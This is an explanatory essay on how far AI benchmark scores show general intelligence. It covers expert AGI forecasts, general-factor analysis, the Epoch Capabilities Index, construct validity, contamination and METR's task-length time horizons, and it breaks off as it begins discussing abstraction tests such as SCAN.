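AAAI asked researchers how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took the survey, about two thirds of them academics. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on AI with a body. If the same share answered the AGI question, the 76% would be about 112 people. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and the answers date from before AAAI's report was published in March 2025. A researcher could also answer "unlikely" and still believe that rising scores show progress toward AGI, but not enough to reach it.

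The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. It questioned them between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and published the answers in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition of AGI was demanding. A commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote gives a different definition, based on top human performance.)

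The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and even odds only some years later.

The question also asked what panellists would agree on, which is not quite the same as asking whether AGI would exist. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* had made a similar criticism of an earlier question from the same panel. Most of the experts are also not AI researchers. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 of the 277 were computer scientists, and the rest were economists, policy researchers and people in industry.

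Their short-term forecasts have tended to be too low. In late 2025, results on hard programming problems already exceeded most panellists' expectations, according to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

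These low forecasts are a reason to suspect that 2050 is also too late. But doing well at programming is far from beating professionals in every office job, and sceptics doubt that one leads to the other.

### Which sceptical predictions have failed

In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. In 2023 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote that "a threshold was reached", in a passage quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. By 2025 judges were picking GPT-4.5 as the human in most of their short chats. Language models have also solved truly new problems, which critics who call them "stochastic parrots" said a system that only recombines its training data could not do. Even Marcus's reply to the *Nature* article acknowledges correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, which had no published answers to copy.

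Several other predictions could be defended whatever the result. Mitchell admits that "common sense" has become an umbrella term for whatever current systems lack, so by that definition machines could always lack it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma is similar, because they can say that any network that behaves systematically has become a symbol system. LeCun's statement about scaling is more specific but still hard to test, because developers who scale models also change the training methods and add tools. If a descendant of today's language models reached human level, LeCun could fairly say that scaling alone had not done it.

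A sceptic can avoid this by naming a task in advance. Marcus once proposed charades, which requires acting, language and a good idea of what the other players are thinking. In 2021 Mitchell said those abilities were far beyond any AI. Anyone can check whether the other players guess the word.

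## Do scores on many tests reflect one general ability?

Evidence of general intelligence has to come from many tasks. Language models' scores on different tasks tend to be correlated, so a model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and science questions too. One general ability may explain this correlation, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people since 1904, and AI researchers have borrowed their statistical methods.

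### From a table of scores to a general factor

The table gives invented scores for five models on three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 60 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 when they rise in perfect step, 0 when neither tends to rise or fall with the other, and −1 when one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Multiplying each model's difference from the average of 50 in mathematics by its difference from the average of 50 in coding, then adding the five products, gives 800. The largest possible total for these scores is 1,000, which they would reach if both tests ranked the models identically, so the correlation is 800 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8. The correlation is also 0.8 between mathematics and reading, and 0.7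 between coding and reading.

Principal component analysis summarizes such a table. It puts the tests on a common scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first principal component, that captures the most variation between models. Here the three weights are almost equal, so the component is close to a plain average, and it accounts for 84% of the variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only a third. The second component captures the most remaining variation. In this table it is the difference between coding and reading, and it accounts for 10%.

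In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, caused this pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute reports that the largest statistical component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. He distinguishes the statistical pattern, which almost nobody disputes, from the claim that a real capacity in the brain causes it.

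Principal component analysis can show how test scores correlate, but it can't show that one general ability causes the correlations. Whenever all the correlations are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight, regardless of what produced the correlations.

### How strong the factor is in AI models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks two at a time using rank correlation, which is based only on the order of the models' scores. The median correlation was 0.73 across 17 or 15 benchmarks (Epoch gives both numbers). It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch swaps these two figures in another passage, but either way a test's subject made little difference. The individual correlations are rough because some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five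 models in common.

Studies of larger samples have also found a general factor. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found one that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. They preferred to call it general achievement, because it resembled people's accumulated knowledge more than their ability to solve new problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor across 10 benchmarks and 156 models.

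The general factor's share of the variation in scores depends on which tests and models researchers include. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a share of about half for benchmarks created since 2023, which range from science questions to computer games. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Neither share shows whether models' abilities are more or less unified than people's, because people took different tests.

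Krakauer also divided models by release date and repeated the analysis with four tests.

| Period | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models then began to specialise, with some better at deep search for a solution and others at broad recall. That may be true, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to show it. The tests were also old by then. When every leading model scores close to full marks, small chance differences decide their ranking, and correlations between tests fall even if the models' abilities still rise together.

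### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most models have not been run on most tests, so comparing their average scores would be unfair to those tested on the hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by using item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who took different exams. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

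score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, its value on the index, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the known scores, without using release dates or computing power.

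GPT-5 has an index value of 150. The first set of ARC-AGI puzzles has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. α(*C* − *D*) is therefore 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.966, and the formula predicts a score of 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the formula predicts 59%. The next table applies the formula to three more models.

| Model | Index value | Predicted score on ARC-AGI | Predicted score on WeirdML |
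|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 99.3% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 99.8% | 91% |

ARC-AGI separates the two older models well but can hardly distinguish the two newer ones. WeirdML still can, because its scores rise more slowly.

Epoch set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The other two values come from *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just set the record. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the other model at the top of the index.

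Epoch had also just changed its calculation to produce a range of plausible values for each model, so it can now estimate, for example, a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The new method treats a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects that this choice affects the results, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Under the formula, a score of 99% on ARC-AGI, taken alone, would put a model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% would put it 33 points above.

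The index works only if one number can summarize a model's scores on many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested an earlier version on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the index's formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

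Separate tests measure the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Ho and colleagues' capability values also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks, so the common factor is useful for prediction. They still say that one number cannot fully describe a model, and that they chose to use one for simplicity.

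### One ability, or many that rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work.

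AI systems have shown both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict ordinary web text, outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks.

The second component of Epoch's data weakly supports the contingent explanation. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and long computer tasks, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was only just larger than one would expect from random data.

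Later models differ in a similar way. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 170 on a mathematics version of the index and 164 on a software version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software version. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. These differences rule out a strict version of the deep explanation, in which developers can change only one ability. They are still consistent with a strong general ability plus some specialised skills, which is how many psychologists describe people.

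The amount developers spend on specialised training data may be better evidence for the contingent explanation, since they would have less reason to buy the data if every skill improved without it. However, training on one kind of task might also help with many others. If the contingent explanation is right, models can keep improving in every area only while developers can afford to work on each ability.

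### Other reasons for the scores to rise together

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Release date has the same effect on AI models' benchmark scores. In one example from Epoch AI, a test's results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Correlations among models released within a few months of each other would be much better evidence of a shared ability.

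Model size is another possible cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters. When Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, the dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on new kinds of test better than an existing method based on scaling laws. This doesn't refute the deep explanation, because a larger network might have more of one general ability. But if the factor only tracks size, researchers learn little more from it than from the parameter count.

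Shared training text and preparation for well-known tests could also make scores rise together. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of openly downloadable models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

Even without any of these influences, a general factor would not prove that a general ability exists. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear just because tests draw on some of the same skills. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will have about 36 skills in common, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. With twelve such tests, the first component would account for about 63% of the variation, close to the roughly 66% that Ilić and Gignac found with twelve real tests.

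Thomson's argument also makes the contrast between deep and contingent less sharp. If most tasks draw on a large stock of shared skills, training on one task will help with others to the extent that they use the same skills. A model could then become broadly capable without any single ability that deserves to be called general intelligence.

### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, replies that the equal steps come from the formula, not the models. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark always counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. Other curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently.

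Lewis accepts that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same, but sees a bigger problem in how people choose benchmarks. People design new benchmarks to separate the current leading models. By Lewis's calculation, benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about one and a half times as steep as those of earlier ones, and many test the kinds of reasoning that newer models are good at.

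Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Part of that acceleration may come from the new tests, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

The same progress can also look steady or explosive depending on the scale. When the index began, a five-point gain meant that models could complete software tasks roughly twice as long. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year means tasks about seven times as long each year. Lewis's objection is a strong one against claims about how much better one model is than another, but it does little to weaken the case for a common factor, because rank correlations do not use the size of the gaps between scores.

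A single scale fits the scores much less well when people take the tests too. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both results. In 2026 researchers therefore fitted a version of the index with four abilities to scores from both models and people. They named the abilities fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks) and legacy question answering.

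This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. As of late August 2026, it put the leading models above every group of people on science and probably between average people and experts on abstract puzzles. The science result may reflect wide recall more than scientific skill. The rankings of people are also uncertain. Only 6% of the table was filled in, so the researchers had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as generalists at all four abilities. Even then, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently. But the basic conflict between the puzzles and the science questions does not depend on these assumptions. The factor in AI scores describes how models differ from one another, and it need not be the ability that makes people generally intelligent.

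### Similar representations inside different networks

Some researchers have looked for a common element inside the networks. A network turns each picture or sentence it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks improve, because all of them are learning about the same world.

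Each network arranges its numbers in its own way, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network treats as similar. For example, two networks agree if both put a photograph of a harbour closest to photographs of boats. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks agreed more with one another. When language models received captions and vision models received the matching pictures, the language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with the vision models. Yet the best agreement between the two kinds was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical choices. The researchers left open whether that was strong agreement obscured by noise or a sign of major differences.

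In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one text model's representations into another's without showing it any matching pairs. That would be very hard if the two models did not organise texts in similar ways.

These results are evidence that different networks learn some of the same structure. They don't show that the networks have one general ability, because two models can sort pictures alike and still differ in how well they plan, remember or learn. Similar representations can also share the same mistake. For example, two networks trained on photographs of cows in fields could both learn to treat grass as part of what identifies a cow.

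### A test that could separate the explanations

Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores correlate with the general component. If one general ability underlies all the scores, a model's index value should predict its performance on a task that no developer has prepared for. The prediction should be poor if developers instead raise each ability separately. The models compared should be close in age and size, because differences in either could produce the correlation by themselves.

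Outsiders do not know what data a model was trained on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention than other tests, which would make the contingent explanation look stronger than it is. Researchers could avoid this bias by choosing the tasks before seeing any results and publishing every score.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from the clinical study of human thinking. The scores correlated positively with standard benchmarks but also reflected distinct abilities. In one test, the model searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only pictures of the boxes, and 0.99 when also given the same information as text. So the result depended heavily on the format as well as on any ability to keep track of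 a search. The original tests are also well known, so the models' training data may include a good deal about them.

A high correlation on an unusual task would still fit Thomson's explanation, since the task might use many skills that models already have. An experiment on a single model would be more informative. A developer could make two copies of it, train only one intensively on programming, and then test both on a wide range of unrelated tasks. The deep explanation predicts that the programming copy will improve at nearly all of them, while the contingent explanation predicts that it will improve mainly on tasks similar to programming. The copies would have the same size and earlier training, so those factors couldn't explain a difference between them.

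## Do test scores hold up outside the test?

Even that experiment would only compare test scores, and people care about test scores because of what they suggest about performance outside the test. A hospital that hears that a model scored 95% on medical exam questions wants to know how the model will do with patients. Whether the hospital can infer this from the score depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well the test measures what its makers claim. Psychologists developed ways to check the validity of tests for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and AI researchers have begun to use them.

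### What makes a test valid

A test has content validity if its questions cover every important part of the ability it is meant to measure. The AIME, an American mathematics exam, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance outside the test. For example, a programming test has it if companies accept code more often from models that scored higher.

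Convergent validity means a test agrees with other tests of the same ability, so two reasoning tests should rank models in much the same order. A test also needs discriminant validity, meaning it agrees less with tests of other things. If a reading test ranks models exactly as a test of factual recall does, it may be measuring only recall.

Many benchmarks come with no evidence on whether their scores hold up outside the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed the papers using the same questions. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 53% offered some evidence of validity, and only 16% used statistics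 to allow for chance when comparing models. These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two specialists reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can also be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, then calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining benchmarks ranked the models.

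Scores on benchmarks with the same label should correlate more strongly than scores on benchmarks with different labels, but for abilities they mostly did not. Scores on reasoning tests correlated with one another, but often just as strongly with scores on knowledge tests, and only summarisation tests formed a distinct group. Scores on many safety tests with the same label barely correlated. Some correlations were at or below zero among tests of bias and among tests of refusing harmful requests.

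Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, short answers that must match exactly, and free answers marked by another language model. A shared format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

BBQ, a popular test of social bias, shows how a test can measure the wrong thing. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to know. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

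The general factor probably explains part of the pattern among abilities, especially because the openly downloadable models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Desai and colleagues did not remove it before comparing concepts, and they suggest that future work should. Until someone does, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is better evidence of overall ability than of reasoning.

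### How a score can mislead

Suppose a model can work out 60% of the questions on a test, but a quarter of the questions and their answers were in its training data. If it remembers all of those answers, it scores 70%, of which 25 points come from memory. Bean and colleagues found that at least 38% of benchmarks reuse material from human exams or earlier benchmarks, which makes such contamination more likely.

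A developer can also tune a model to a well-known test without seeing the answers, by training it on thousands of similar questions. The model improves, but perhaps only at questions written in that style. Kearns cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores.

If 4% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a model that is always right scores 96%, and a model that scores 99% has probably memorised the errors. The scoring rule can be faulty too. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an audit of ten benchmarks for AI agents, in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. On a similar set of shopping tasks, success rates changed by up to nine points depending on which language model played the customer.

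Selective reporting can mislead even when the test is sound. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model and reports only the highest score. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of two points, the reported score will, on average, be about three points above the versions' true level. Kearns cites evidence that such reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers.

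### Making the test again

One way to find out how much a score depends on a particular set of questions is to write new questions using the same method. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet in 2019. They collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing image classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. The most recent winners kept their lead, though they should have lost most of it if years of competition had only tuned the classifiers to the old photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

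OpenAI carried out a similar check in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can use a software flaw to run code of its choosing. OpenAI recognised that exposure to past flaws might have affected the result, so it built a new version covering June to August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on that version.

This drop is far larger than the one on ImageNet. Memorization is the obvious explanation, although the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The ImageNet check covered many models, which made it possible to distinguish between these explanations. The new test is probably harder if all models' scores fall together and their ranking stays the same, but if the models with the most recent training data fall furthest, they had probably seen the old answers. Astra's 39% score on new flaws still shows real ability,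 and it is the better figure for estimating what Astra could do to software next month.

### FrontierMath from launch to saturation

Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research-level problems that Epoch AI keeps private. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the news site QbitAI. Later that year GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and OpenAI declared the tier saturated in *GPT-6 Astra*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, observes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

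OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, while Epoch holds back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems over two runs, including five of the 20 held-out problems. That is 25% of the held-out problems, compared with 11% of the ones OpenAI has. With so few problems, the difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what training on the answers would produce. Astra can have missed only about one problem, so access to some of the problems cannot explain its score either.

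Mathematics is the clearest case of a benchmark score holding up outside the test. Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, whose answers it could not have memorised, and OpenAI published two more results, on the gaps between prime numbers, when it released the model.

The saturation of Tier 4 shows that a model can solve extremely hard problems that are stated exactly and have a definite answer, but not that it is equally far ahead elsewhere. As noze points out, Astra came last in the same set of results on Humanity's Last Exam, a wide-ranging collection of expert questions.

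### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR tries to make scores easier to interpret by measuring a task's difficulty in human working time, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. (If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

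Suppose an agent's fitted logistic curve gives it an 80% chance of success at tasks that take people 15 minutes and a 20% chance at tasks that take them four hours. Its odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, a 16-fold drop. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, and on a logistic curve every doubling divides the odds by the same amount, so each one halves the odds.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
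|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The agent's horizon is one hour. Real agents' success rates often fall more gradually as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. On that curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, and GPT-5 would still have roughly a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

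The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. An AI's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. Of the tasks near its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

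The longest horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. In November 2025 METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. By March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the range grew from about five times the bottom to more than twelve times, because the test set had too few tasks that the best models failed. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

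On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The new tasks are long enough to measure the leading models again, at least roughly. But METR's own title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

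The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks also affects horizon estimates. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

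A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the finding affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

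Much of the public evidence on AI progress also comes from this one programme. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the record up to August 2026 and traced 52 of 71 quantitative results to METR. If METR's tasks favour machines in some way, most of the 71 results will share that bias.

### Whole jobs and paid work

METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with full instructions, and a computer can mark the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The November update therefore included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).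 Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Two tests from autumn 2025 measured models on work people are paid to do, and their results were far apart. In OpenAI's GDPval, models produced single pieces of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, from 44 occupations. Professionals compared each one with a human expert's version without knowing which was which, and they rated the best model's work at least as good in just under half of cases. In the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, agents attempted 240 complete freelance projects, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Those models are now out of date, but the gap shows that a model that can write a good report from a full brief may be unable to complete a whole project to a standard a client would accept.

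MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR launched in June 2026, tests models on complete software jobs. The model has to rebuild a real program from scratch, working alone for up to several weeks, and some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines. Bogaart and colleagues report that the best score in early July was 56%. However, the model works from an existing program, which is a more exact specification than most clients supply.

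The most direct evidence comes from inside the AI companies. In its November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of around three hours, less than a tenth of the working week that Astra managed on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success, with horizons extrapolated from METR's results 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's.

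These ratios probably overstate the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take METR's contractors a day or more. Naam also used estimates derived from the Epoch index where METR had no direct measurement. But familiarity would have to make people more than ten times faster to explain the whole gap, which is hard to believe. The benchmark horizon is a poor guide to the length of job an AI can take over, even in software and AI research, where it should work best. The internal figures are rising too. OpenAI's success rate on those two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March.

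### A study that could show prediction

A high benchmark score and a successful trial at a company can concern different things, even when they seem to support each other. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a model that does well on legal questions and a law firm whose lawyers work well with an AI product. The benchmark tested the model alone on supplied texts, while the firm used a product with a search tool and had lawyers check the output. Neither result shows that a higher benchmark score would mean better work at the firm. Such gaps have already misled people. Sellers of legal research tools advertised that the tools' design kept them from inventing material, but a later evaluation found invented material in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

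To close the gap, researchers would need to measure the same systems on both benchmarks and real jobs. They could draw jobs at random from those a firm receives, give them to many models with recorded benchmark scores, and have clients judge the results without knowing who or what had done the work. The models would need the same tools and human checking that the firm uses. The study would also need more models than most comparisons have had. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% distortion between two versions of one test would take roughly 23 to 31 systems, and real jobs vary more than test questions do.

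The researchers should publish their predictions before they receive the clients' verdicts. They should then compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of predictions based only on each model's release date, because newer models tend to do better at almost everything. A benchmark is worth using for these predictions only if its scores can predict which of two models released in the same month will do better work.

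## Do neural networks form abstractions or match familiar patterns?

A model may do well on a benchmark but badly at the job because it has learned something narrower than the benchmark's designers intended. For example, a program that has memorised a million sums will pass most addition tests and fail only on sums it hasn't memorised, while a program that has learned to add can add any two numbers. Abstraction means learning a rule or concept separately from the examples that taught it, so that it can be applied to new material. General intelligence seems to need abstraction, since nobody can supply examples of every task in advance.

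Researchers test for abstraction in two ways. They can change something that should make no difference, such as the names in an arithmetic problem, and see whether the answers stay right. They can also combine familiar parts in ways that don't appear in the training data. A system that has learned the underlying rule should answer correctly in both cases.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) warns that inconsistent answers, from people or from models, do not prove that an abstract rule is missing. People who know how to add still make mistakes in a long column of figures. Psychologists separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a given occasion. Correct answers do not prove that the rule is present either, because a large enough stock of patterns will cover many cases that look new.

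### Recombining familiar parts

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a miniature language called SCAN. A network reads a command such as "jump around right" and must output the actions, in this case a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, so the researchers could control exactly which combinations the network saw.

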